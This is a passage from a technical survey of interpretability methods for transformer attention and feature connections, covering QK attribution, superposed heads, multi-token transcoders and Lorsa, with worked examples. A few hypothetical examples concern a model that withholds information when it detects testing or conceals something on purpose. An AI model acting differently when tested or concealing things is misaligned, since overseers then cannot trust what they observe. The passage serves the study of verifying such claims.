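Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens on which i′ is strongly active:

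TWERA = V × average(z_i × z_i′) / average(z_i′)

Suppose V is 0.5 and the dataset has 1,000 tokens. Feature i has activation 4 on ten of them, and feature i′ has activation 2 on the same ten and on ten others. ERA is 0.5 × 40/1,000 = 0.02, which is i's average contribution to i′ per token across the dataset. TWERA is 0.5 × 0.08/0.04 = 1, which is the average contribution on tokens where i′ is active, since i contributes 2 on half of them and nothing on the other half.

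Sorting by TWERA gave the game feature a much more sensible list of connections, but some of the new entries had extremely small weights and ranked highly because the features were often active together. The method also handles inhibition poorly. Suppose a feature for being tested has a weight of −6 to a feature for withholding information, and this always keeps the withholding feature at zero when the testing feature is active. The two features are then never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero despite the connection's decisive effect.

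Both measures cover only the direct path. One could extend ERA to a head by multiplying its OV weight by the average of z_i(s) × A(t,s). But this would average frozen contributions, and in the example with two positions, each of them would have the wrong sign for small changes in i. Averaging over more texts would not fix this, because the calculation leaves out the same effect on every text.

### Which weights matter on average

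Turner and colleagues tested more directly which weights a model needs. They wrote their small transformer as about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, including separate weights for the QK and OV circuits. Because the model has no normalisation, these weights, together with the transcoder's error term, reproduce its computation exactly. They then measured two properties:

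- **Effectiveness** is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change, on average, without the weight. They computed it for every weight on about 537 million tokens.
- **Helpfulness** is the average rise in loss when they remove the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight. Measuring it is expensive, so they did so only for selected weights and random samples.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths override it. Sorting by effectiveness instead of size removed "utions" from the top of the list and moved "E" up to second place.

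Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. In the middle of the range, however, helpful and harmful weights were mixed and could not be distinguished by their effectiveness.

The remaining weights are still too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although not all of these results were statistically significant. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of this one-layer model's weights (about 8 million), and keeping 99% would take 13.6% (about 45 million). They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's circuits, and they expect a better choice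 of features to help more than a better measure.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, applied co-activation weighting to models that classify images. They multiplied each global weight by the share of cases in which both features are active. For each of 50 types of object, they took the ten earlier features with the highest weighted connections and fixed each at its average activation. This lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, from 0.60 to 0.22. Accuracy fell only to 0.48 when they chose features by unweighted global weights, and to 0.50 when they chose them by co-activation alone. Fixing random features did not lower accuracy. The methods ranked in the same order on two other models, where co-activation weighting produced smaller drops, from 0.76 to 0.62 and from 0.70 to 0.44. Combining global weights with co-activation therefore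 finds the features that matter for typical images better than using either alone.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting circuit input-invariant. That is true of the global weight, but the co-activation frequency depends on the set of images used to measure it. They acknowledge that their transcoders reflect attention only indirectly. In a separate analysis, they searched for features strongly connected to an object's main feature but rarely active with it, and found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. They treat these as shortcuts that the model should not rely on. Weighting by co-activation ranks such rare pairs lower, though they may matter most to someone worried about unusual inputs.

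### Rare inputs and complete sets

These averages can also hide rare exceptions. A rise of 0.01 nats in the average loss could come from a rise of 10 nats on one token in a thousand, with no change on the rest. So some of the weights that Turner and colleagues removed may be decisive on rare texts.

The same is true of connections that a dataset never uses. If two features are never active together in 150 million tokens, a standard statistical bound gives 95% confidence that they are active together less than about once in 50 million tokens. A model that processes 10 billion tokens could still activate both up to about 200 times. The bound assumes that the tokens are independent samples of the text the model will encounter. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, and the assumption fails completely if someone writes a text to activate both features.

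Olah and colleagues think it likely that analyses of alignment can mostly ignore interference weights, because these weights are noise that training did not favor. They are not fully convinced, though, and they mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Whether a model has learned to conceal something on purpose may well depend only on the useful weights. But a claim that one feature never promotes another has to account for the interference weights too, since they affect the model whenever their source features are active.

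Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they did not have to rely on an average. They plotted each feature's activation for every pair, and the plots fully describe what activates the features on that set. The plots also exposed mistakes in labels that the researchers had based on examples from ordinary text. One feature that had looked like a detector for sums ending in 5 turned out to respond to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

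## Reading from the weights where a head attends

Frozen attention patterns do not explain why a head attended where it did. Researchers use QK attribution to look for the reason in the QK circuit, whose weights are fixed, like those of the OV circuit. One can compute a coefficient for each pair of features without running the model. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and added the results to attribution graphs.

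### The score as a sum over pairs of features

With the constant divisor included, a head's attention score between a destination t and a source s is

score(t,s) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s / √m

where m is the length of the head's query and key vectors. The formula is bilinear: if the stream at one position stays the same, the score is a linear function of the stream at the other. If each stream is a sum, we can therefore multiply the two sums out term by term.

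Suppose a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream just before the head. At each position, the stream is then

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + r

where b is a constant vector, the same at every position, and r is the error term. Transcoder features alone would not be enough here, because they cover only what the MLPs write, and a head also reads the embeddings and the outputs of earlier heads.

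Multiplying out pairs every feature i at the destination with every feature j at the source. Each pair contributes

z_i(t) × z_j(s) × c_ij, where c_ij = d_iᵀ W_QK d_j / √m

The QK coefficient c_ij depends only on weights. The two activations depend on the text.

The remaining terms involve b or r. A key feature combined with the constant b on the query side biases the head toward some kind of content, whatever the destination token is. A query feature combined with b on the key side adds the same amount to the score of every source position. Leaving normalisation aside, this doesn't change the attention pattern, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Terms with r have no fixed coefficient, since r is a different vector each time.

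In this invented example, the destination is a second "Aunt" in a text, the source is an earlier "Sally", and each has two features.

| | Key: any name (activation 1) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (activation 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: a name comes next (activation 2) | coefficient 0.5, contribution 1 | coefficient 1, contribution 4 |
| Query: sad mood (activation 1) | coefficient 0, contribution 0 | coefficient −0.5, contribution −1 |

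The score is 1 + 4 + 0 − 1 = 4. If the aunt-or-uncle feature were inactive, it would be 1.

A real score has many more terms. With 44 active features at each position, there are 1,936 pairs. Suppose all activations are 1 and the coefficients of unrelated pairs are about 0.01 in size. Their sum is then about 0.4 if the signs are random and 19 if they are all the same. Coefficients like these are hard to avoid because training can't set each one separately. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 268 million coefficients for each head, but if the query and key vectors have 64 numbers each, they all derive from about 2 million numbers. Interference therefore affects QK coefficients as well.

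### From the score to the attention weight

Because of the softmax, the head's attention to "Sally" depends on the scores of the other positions as well as on the score of 4 for "Sally". If there is only one other position, "Sally" gets 0.88 of the attention when that position has a score of 2 and 0.12 when it has a score of 6, even though the four coefficients are the same.

Many low-scoring positions can reduce another position's attention weight as much as one high-scoring position can. If a hundred positions each have a score of 2, a position with a score of 4 gets an attention weight of only 0.07. But the ratio between two attention weights doesn't depend on the other positions. It equals e raised to the difference between the two scores, so a position with a score of 4 always gets about 7.4 times as much attention as one with a score of 2.

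Normalisation also affects where a head attends. The divisor at the destination scales all the scores by the same factor. If it doubles, scores of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1, and the first position's share of the attention drops from 0.88 to 0.73. Each source position has its own divisor, so these divisors can also change which position scores higher.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not how they compete with one another. Understanding why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to another. They compute the contributions at every position, including the negative ones, but cannot automatically identify the inhibitory effects that matter, so someone has to look for them by hand.

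### Finding the heads behind an edge

Most heads have nothing to do with a given edge in an attribution graph, so one must first find those that do. For an edge from feature i at position s to feature i′ at position t in the next layer, Kamath and colleagues compute a "head loading" for each head:

z_i(s) × z_i′(t) × (d_i′ · W_OV d_i) × A(t,s)

This is close to the three-factor formula for a connection through a head. It also multiplies by the activation of i′, and it uses the decoder vector of i′ instead of the encoder vector because the paper treats a sparse autoencoder's encoder only as a tool for inferring activations. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with an OV factor of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4, while a head with −0.2 and 0.1 has a loading of −0.12. The first head accounts for nearly all of the edge, so its QK circuit is the one to examine.

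The formula works only if the information passes through a single head. The weight of an edge between transcoder features is the sum of the contributions from all the routes between them, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 12 heads per layer, as in GPT-2 small, there are 2,197 routes across three layers and 4.8 million across six, without counting the choice of intermediate positions. A backward pass computes this sum without separating out each head's share.

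Kamath and colleagues get around this by "checkpointing", which means putting features at every layer so that no edge passes through more than one head in succession. They tried multi-token transcoders, which replace whole attention layers, and sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer. With both, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. They settled on sparse autoencoders for the whole residual stream at each layer.

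The drawback is that the MLPs are no longer linear. An edge through an MLP runs through the real neurons, and its strength is a gradient that is valid only near one input. Kamath and colleagues warn that such edges may be hard to interpret or specific to the prompt. Someone making a claim about every input loses the fixed connection weights that made transcoders attractive. One could use a transcoder for the MLP and a residual-stream autoencoder for the QK coefficients, but the two dictionaries would contain different features, and one would have to show which features correspond.

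### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues could not explain the "Aunt Sally" prompt, which reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". A small set of heads carries the name from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues found that two kinds of feature pair raise these heads' scores. One makes the heads attend to any name, and the other to names of aunts and uncles.

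The second kind works only if the "Sally" position already contains the information that the name is an aunt's, which other heads supply. At "Sally", these heads' query features for first names combine with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", so they attend to the title and copy it to the name.

To test this, the researchers changed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" in the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They changed the features only where those heads compute their attention scores, not in what the heads copy. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers suspect that they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half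 as many. A finding about one head's QK coefficients is therefore weak evidence about whether the model as a whole will move the information.

When the prompt uses "Aunt Mary Sue" instead of "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt Mary", two groups of feature pairs contribute independently. In one, a query feature for "Mary" combines with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and in the other, features for names of aunts and uncles combine with each other. Pairs that mix features from the two groups contribute little. The constant on the query side also combines with general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in any context.

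In the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature at the source position. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side constant, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Features that represent having to answer a multiple-choice question increase the score further. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of answer B, injecting them on those of A or C, and observing how the model's answer changed. They could not establish how the model recognises 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to draw on the question and the year, but error nodes hide what the other tokens contribute.

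Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is a given color. They found that different heads carry information from "banana" to the color word depending on whether the color is right. When the color is yellow, "concordance heads" carry it and activate a feature for plausible properties of things. When the color is red, "discordance heads" carry it and activate a feature for statements that do not fit. They did not find clear evidence of the expected method, in which the model works out the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question. The features that the heads read at "banana" are much the same in both cases, so a graph with frozen patterns would not show why the outcome differs.

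The QK coefficients show that the pair of yellow and banana raises the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while the pair of red and banana does the opposite. The researchers left the word "yellow" in the prompt but suppressed a yellow feature and injected a red one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer, although turning a "No" into a "Yes" took more scaling than the reverse. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement and must all agree, while one discordance head can be enough to reject it.

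The same heads also seem to check sums. Given "18+5=23", the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5", because a feature for numbers at intervals of 5 combines with the feature for 5. When the second number is 6, the signs reverse. Kamath and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues of the weight matrix W_QK tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means the attention score rises when both positions contain the same direction.

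That property holds for every input, but it is a tendency across many directions and does not show what the heads do with a particular pair. The researchers also chose the prompts for the case studies and give no success rate over a larger sample. They name each head after its role on the prompt under study and do not expect it to play only that role elsewhere.

### Rotary position encoding

Kamath and colleagues leave position out of the "Aunt Sally" case, although it should matter. If a text mentions several people with titles, the head at "Sally" should attend to the nearest title.

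GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, so position is part of the residual stream. It can therefore appear among the features, and the formula for c_ij needs no change. Many newer models use rotary position encoding instead. They divide each query and key into pairs of numbers and, before taking the dot product, rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the difference between the query's and key's angles, which is proportional to the distance between the tokens.

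If a single pair of numbers turns by 0.5 radians per token and its coefficient is 1 at distance 0, the coefficient is 0.88 at distance 1 and −0.99 at distance 6. A real head adds up many such pairs, which turn at different speeds, so its coefficients may change less abruptly. But each coefficient still depends on distance, and its sign can be different for neighbouring tokens than for tokens further apart.

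The weights still determine the coefficient at any given distance, and they also give an upper bound on its size that holds at every distance. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so one can compute this bound by multiplying the lengths of the query part and the key part for each pair of numbers, adding up the products, and dividing by √m. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep a single fixed bilinear core even when attention includes bias or rotary terms.

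### Searching the coefficients without a prompt

The case studies start from a prompt and examine only the features active on it. A general description of a head requires searching the whole table of coefficients for the pairs that matter.

The decomposition is older than the work on Haiku. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) report in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* that Ge and colleagues split attention scores into pairs of sparse autoencoder features in 2024 and used the result to study both single prompts and heads in general. Kamath and colleagues mention two other early approaches. One trained autoencoders together with a mask over the feature pairs and penalised the mask for letting many pairs through. The other followed features that one head copies and a later head uses in its attention scores.

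*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses only the weights to find the features that matter for attention. It computes the coefficient of every pair of features for every head in the next layer of two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. To decide which coefficients are large, it applies a softmax to each query feature's row of coefficients, as though that feature were attending to all the features in the dictionary at once. A feature counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its ten largest simulated attention weights add up to more than 0.95. On average across layers, 40% of features in Gemma 2 2B, 54% in Gemma 2 9B and 10% in Llama met this criterion.

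The researchers then switched off up to 100 of these specialists per layer, each on the prompt that activates it most. They measured the change in the attention pattern by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The median divergence ranged from 0.010 to 0.246 across layers. For comparison, changing an even split between two positions to 57 to 43 gives a divergence of about 0.01, and changing it to 81 to 19 gives about 0.25. Switching off a specialist typically had about a hundred times the effect of switching off a comparable feature that was not a specialist. The table therefore identifies features that influence attention, at least where they are most active.

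The simulated attention weights, however, rest on assumptions that no real text meets. In the simulation, each position contains only one feature, and each feature in the dictionary occupies exactly one position. The calculation normalises every decoder vector separately, which gives each feature the full length of a normalised residual stream. In a real text, many features share that length. Suppose the simulation gives one key feature a score 5 higher than another, which would mean attention weights of 0.993 and 0.007. If the query feature and both key features each make up only a tenth of the stream's length at their positions, the difference shrinks to 0.05 and the weights become 0.51 and 0.49.

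In the paper, scores with and without this normalisation rank features similarly, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99, but this comparison does not test the normalisation that takes place in a real text. The paper also acknowledges that competition against a whole dictionary is stricter than competition among the few hundred features that may be active in practice. It suggests this as one reason for Llama's lower share, since Llama's dictionary is twice as large. The formula also contains no rotation, although all three models use rotary encoding, so strictly speaking its coefficients apply at distance 0, where a token attends to itself.

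### Rules and distractors

Friedman and colleagues combined the QK coefficients with the OV circuit to write rules that can be tested on text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and tried to predict when the autoencoder's features fire. In one example, a feature fires on "then" when "If" appeared earlier. The rule requires a query feature for "then", a key feature for "If", a positive QK coefficient between them, and a positive OV connection from the key feature to the output feature.

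For each output feature, they took the 100 key features with the strongest OV connections and, for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest QK coefficients. This gave 10,000 candidate rules, which they ranked either by weights alone or by gradients measured on a small amount of text. They predicted that the output feature would fire whenever at least one of the chosen rules matched. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though the results were worse in later layers. Ranking by gradients took fewer rules to find more of the cases in which a feature fired, but it also produced more false alarms.

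The test was relatively easy because it left out texts on which a feature was only weakly active. For each feature, it compared the 100 texts that activated it most with 100 random texts on which it was inactive.

The cases where these rules fail are more useful for judging claims about every input. One feature fires at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Friedman and colleagues call the feature for such a word a distractor. A distractor has a higher QK coefficient with the query than the intended key feature does, and a negative OV connection to the output.

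They give inconsistent figures for the share of features that have a distractor, which is over a quarter, over a third or a majority in different parts of the paper. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a rule also contained the distractor. They added one to four copies of the distracting word to the beginning of texts that matched a rule in the first layer, and the average activation fell further with each copy. Someone who looks only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly would probably never notice this effect, because those texts don't contain the distractor.

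Other features depend on how often a word occurs. One first-layer feature responds more strongly when "games" appears several times. Competition between positions for attention can produce this effect. Suppose each "games" has a score of 2 and the first token of the text has a score of 4. A single "games" gets 0.12 of the attention, and five get 0.40 in total. No single coefficient changes, and a rule that only checks whether the word is present would not capture the difference.

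### Contrastive covariance

All of these methods depend on a dictionary of features, and whatever the dictionary fails to capture ends up in the error terms. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work without one. They begin with a property that a person has chosen, such as belonging to the category of fruit, and proceed as follows:

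1. They collect query vectors from prompts that ask for the fruit in a list, together with the key vectors of the items.
2. For each query q and key k, they form the matrix qkᵀ, which contains the product of every number in q with every number in k.
3. They average this matrix over the keys that are fruit, average it again over the keys that are not, and subtract the second average from the first. Anything unrelated to the category should appear equally in both averages and cancel.
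4. A singular value decomposition of the difference shows which directions in the query and key vectors carry the property, and how many there are.

In small artificial tasks with known answers, the method found the correct number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all of them, but not when two properties needed more dimensions than the head had.

Three heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pick out the items of a requested category. Each of five categories corresponded to a single direction. Swapping the five-dimensional part of the keys between two items moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than swapping a random part of the same size. Some attention did not move, which suggests that the heads also use features the method had not found.

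They also examined heads that find the right box after a text such as "the jam is in box Z". These heads use both the order in which the items appear, which takes up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the item, which takes up nine or ten. Exchanging both parts moved most of the attention. The method can split each score into parts due to order and identity, plus a remainder. The remainder is not zero, so a claim about the head that covers every input would need a limit on the remainder's size.

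Lee and colleagues point out that one has to know what to look for before starting. The directions are also averages over a set of prompts, so they can change with the choice of prompts, unlike the coefficients.

### Fixed coefficients and variable rivals

In this analysis, only the QK coefficients stay the same on every input, and in models with rotary encoding they do so only for a given distance between tokens. The sign of a pair's contribution is then also fixed, as with OV weights. If yellow and banana have a positive coefficient in a concordance head at a distance of three tokens, they raise the attention score in any text where both features are active at that distance.

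A claim about one source feature and all possible queries requires checking a whole column of the table. Suppose a developer wants to show that a feature representing "being tested" never increases a head's attention to the position where it is active. If the feature's coefficients with all query features and with the query constant are zero or negative, it can't raise the score at that position, apart from its effects on normalisation and its interaction with the error term. If the other scores stay the same, it can't raise the attention weight there either. With 16,384 features, however, more than 16,000 coefficients must all be zero or negative, and even one positive coefficient caused by interference would break the argument. The developer may do better to restrict the claim to texts on which only certain query features are active.

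The coefficients do not determine which features a text activates or which other positions compete for attention. The "twitter" example shows that a single added word can be enough to divert a head. To guarantee that a head attends to a position, one needs a minimum gap g between its score and the score of every rival. With n rivals, the attention weight is then at least

1 / (1 + n e⁻ᵍ)

With a hundred rival positions, a score gap of 2 guarantees the intended position only 0.07 of the attention, while a gap of 10 guarantees it more than 0.99. Proving such a gap requires a lower bound on the score at the intended position and an upper bound on the score at any other position the text might contain. These bounds depend on the coefficients, how active the features can become, and how large the error terms can be.

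## When one function is spread across several heads

A proof that one head always attends to a certain position would not show what its layer does there, because other heads in the layer may add to its output or cancel it. This is a particular problem under attention superposition, where one attention function is spread over several heads, or one head takes part in several functions.

Suppose two heads carry an earlier feature to a later one, with OV weights of +10 and −9. On ordinary text, both put an attention weight of 0.8 on the earlier feature's position, so the connection weight is 8 − 7.2 = 0.8. On an unusual text, the second head attends to another word instead, and its attention weight on the earlier feature's position falls to 0.1. The connection weight is now 8 − 0.9 = 7.1, almost nine times as large, although the first head behaves the same way on both texts. Someone who had studied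 only the first head would have expected 8 on both texts, while someone who had measured the whole layer on ordinary text would have expected 0.8.

### Toy models and a worked skip-trigram

Much of the theory comes from toy models, which are tiny networks that researchers train on artificial data. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan described one in the May 2023 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They trained it on skip-trigrams, which are rules such as "if 0 appeared earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4", written "0 … 1 → 4". The rules shared their first token, as in "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5". A head that attends back to the 0 copies the same information whether the current token is 1 or 2, so it can't promote 4 in one case and 5 in the other. When there were more such rules than heads, the models encoded each rule in at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head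 superposition and advised caution in studying any head in isolation.

At that point they did not know what algorithm the model used. In the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that two heads can implement a large number of these rules without error. One head attends to the current token and predicts as if the 0 were present. The other attends to the 0 if there is one, and outputs nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the predicting head added.

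We can follow this by hand with invented numbers. The predicting head gives the current token an attention score of 8 and every other token a score of 0. When it attends to a "1" token, it adds 6 to the logit for "4". The cancelling head gives a "0" token a score of 8, the current token a score of 4, and every other token a score of 0. When it attends to a "1" token, it subtracts 6 from the logit for "4". No other token affects that logit.

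| Text | Predicting head's attention to the 1 | Cancelling head's attention to the 1 | Total push on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 7, 1 | 0.999 | 0.018 | 5.9 |
| 3, 7, 1 | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.2 |
| 100 tokens without a 0, then 1 | 0.968 | 0.353 | 3.7 |

The model handles the two short texts as intended. On the long text, a hundred irrelevant tokens take most of the cancelling head's attention but hardly any of the predicting head's, so the model promotes 4 although the rule doesn't apply. A push of 3.7 makes 4 about 40 times more likely relative to a token that neither head promotes. If the two heads gave identical scores to everything except the 0, the cancellation would be exact for texts of any length. Whether the cancellation fails therefore depends on details of the QK circuits that have almost no effect on short texts.

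Anyone who looked only at the predicting head would wrongly conclude that a 1 promotes 4 in every text and that the 0 is irrelevant. The OV weights of both heads together show only that the push on 4 lies between −6 and +6.

The models that Conerly and colleagues trained divided the work less neatly, with each head handling some of the skip-trigrams. After finding the algorithm, the researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word, since the task has a natural solution with two heads.

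A later toy model, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, comes closer to the original idea. Five artificial heads with random, sparse OV circuits and attention patterns produced a target output, and a model with fewer heads was trained to reproduce it. The learned solutions resembled how features share dimensions in earlier toy models. But the researchers generated the attention patterns at random instead of computing them from queries and keys, so the model doesn't show how superposed heads compute where to attend.

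*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* does include that decision. Each text contains two numbers from 1 to 4, which may be equal, and the model must predict a token that depends on the pair. Each of its two heads learned a strict priority order. The first attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The second uses the reverse order, starting with 1.

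Suppose the text contains a 3 and a 4. The first head attends to the 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there had been one, so its attention to the 3 rules out the pair (2, 3), and it promotes the answers for (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The second head attends to the 4. It would have attended to a 1 if there had been one, so it promotes only the answers for (2, 4), (3, 4) and (4, 4). The correct answer, for (3, 4), is the only one that both heads promote.

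Each head's output here depends on another token being absent from the text. Adding a 2 makes the first head attend to it instead, and the 3 no longer affects the prediction, even though the OV weights for 3 have not changed.

This task doesn't strictly require two heads either. The researchers found that one head can solve it if its internal vectors have at least four dimensions. Models with two such heads still tended to split the task between them, but one of the researchers later wrote that the result seemed much less impressive.

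### Multi-token transcoders

To look for distributed functions in a real model, one needs a unit that can draw on several heads at once. In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, introduced multi-token transcoders for this purpose. A multi-token transcoder imitates a whole attention layer in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream before the layer and computes the activation z_i(s) of each feature i at every source position s.
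2. Each feature has a head-loading vector, which contains one number ℓ for every head in the layer. The transcoder multiplies each head's recorded attention pattern by its loading and adds up the results, which gives the feature a pattern of its own: P_i(t,s) = ℓ_i1 A₁(t,s) + ℓ_i2 A₂(t,s) + …
3. At the destination t, the transcoder adds up P_i(t,s) × z_i(s) over all source positions and writes the feature's decoder vector, multiplied by this total.

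These weights stay fixed after training, whereas the head loadings that Kamath and colleagues use to explain an edge are specific to one prompt. An additional attention pattern, in which every position attends only to itself, lets a feature behave like an MLP feature and move no information between positions. The training loss is essentially the same as for an ordinary transcoder.

In the skip-trigram example, a single feature for "1" with loadings of +1 and −1 could replace both heads. Its combined pattern at the current position would be 0.98, 0.03 and 0.61 on the three texts. This one unit would contain the whole function, including the failure on the long text, so nobody could mistake one head's part for the whole. But the combined pattern depends on the text as much as the two original patterns do. A combined pattern can also be negative or exceed 1, because the loadings can. From the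 weights alone, we can tell only that it lies between the sum of the negative loadings and the sum of the positive ones.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had patterns that a person could describe, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

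To test for superposition, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens with no apparent relation. They treat this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. They also trained a sparse autoencoder jointly on the heads of layers 4 and 10. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with comparable error, which suggests that some functions extend over several layers. If so, a bound computed for one layer would cover only part of such a function. The researchers ask readers to treat all these results like preliminary ones shared at a lab meeting.

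Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns, so they can't be used to explain why a head attended where it did. Jermyn and colleagues tried to find this out separately by pairing each query feature with exactly one key feature and reconstructing the pattern from these pairs. With one direction per feature, they struggled to match the original patterns using a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspect that pairs of single directions are too simple to describe how attention patterns form.

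### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train new heads with QK circuits of their own. Their method, Lorsa, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Each Lorsa head h reads one direction v_h from the residual stream and writes one direction o_h. Its activation at position t is

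z_h(t) = sum over s of A_h(t,s) × (v_h · x_s)

where x_s is the stream at position s and A_h is the head's own attention pattern. At each position, Lorsa keeps only the K heads with the largest activations. Its output is the sum of z_h(t) × o_h over those heads.

The queries and keys can use more than one direction. He et al. found that the imitation became much worse when they used fewer QK dimensions than the original heads have, so they kept the original number and saved parameters by letting groups of Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. In Pythia-160M, a layer with 12 heads became a Lorsa layer with about 6,000 heads in 96 groups, with 64 heads active at each position. In Llama 3.1 8B, 32 heads became about 32,000 in 256 groups, with 128 active. Each Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the layer it replaces. It is trained to match the original layer's output, using squared error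 as the loss, on text drawn from a set of 800 million tokens.

About a quarter of the learned units (Lorsa heads) correspond to several original heads. One is an induction unit for the word "you", split almost equally between two heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M. Others match functions that researchers had already attributed to single heads, such as continuing a number sequence. An automated test of how well explanations fit compared Lorsa heads with sparse autoencoder features layer by layer. Lorsa heads scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

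For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama, three Lorsa heads bring the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads do the same for 62. A graph that showed only one of these heads would not identify the number.

A Lorsa head's pattern is no less dependent on the input than that of an ordinary head. It comes from the same softmax over the same text, so a strong rival at another position can still take the attention away. The contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature i′ through a Lorsa head is

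z_i(s) × A_h(t,s) × (v_h · d_i) × (o_h · e_i′)

provided the head is among the K most active ones, and zero otherwise. The last two factors are fixed. Selecting the top K adds a dependence that ordinary attention doesn't have, since a head can drop out because K unrelated heads became more active.

Lorsa doesn't make bounds from the OV weights easier to prove, either. Showing that one feature never promotes another through an ordinary layer of Pythia-160M requires 12 OV weights to be zero or negative, while the Lorsa layer requires this of about 6,000. When some are positive, the limit of 64 active heads helps a little, because the connection weight can't exceed the sum of the 64 largest OV weights.

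Lorsa may give a better description of when a head attends. If a Lorsa head has only one function, its QK coefficients should point to one kind of query and one kind of key, and someone could state and test the condition. But the coefficients belong to the Lorsa head, and He and colleagues found that Lorsa does not simply copy the original QK circuits. Training compares only the outputs, so two attention patterns that lead to the same output on the training text count as equally good, though they may differ on other text. A multi-token transcoder, by contrast, uses the original patterns but does not explain them.

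### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders. In the conference version of the Lorsa paper (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the group describes an early attempt to make every part of a toy transformer sparse, and reports that it revealed clean circuits for the whole model. The group has also built what it calls a complete replacement model for the language model Qwen3-1.7B, in which Lorsa heads replace the attention layers and transcoder features replace the MLPs. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can generate the replacement model's attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. The configuration listed there has about 16,000 Lorsa heads per layer, with 64 active.

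The combination makes the edges much simpler. Each Lorsa head has its own node in the graph, and all movement between positions passes through these nodes, so the graph doesn't need to add up many routes through ordinary heads. An edge into a Lorsa head is the product of an activation, one attention weight and a fixed number. An edge from a Lorsa head to a later transcoder feature stays at the same position and contains no attention weight. Normalisation still rescales both kinds of edge.

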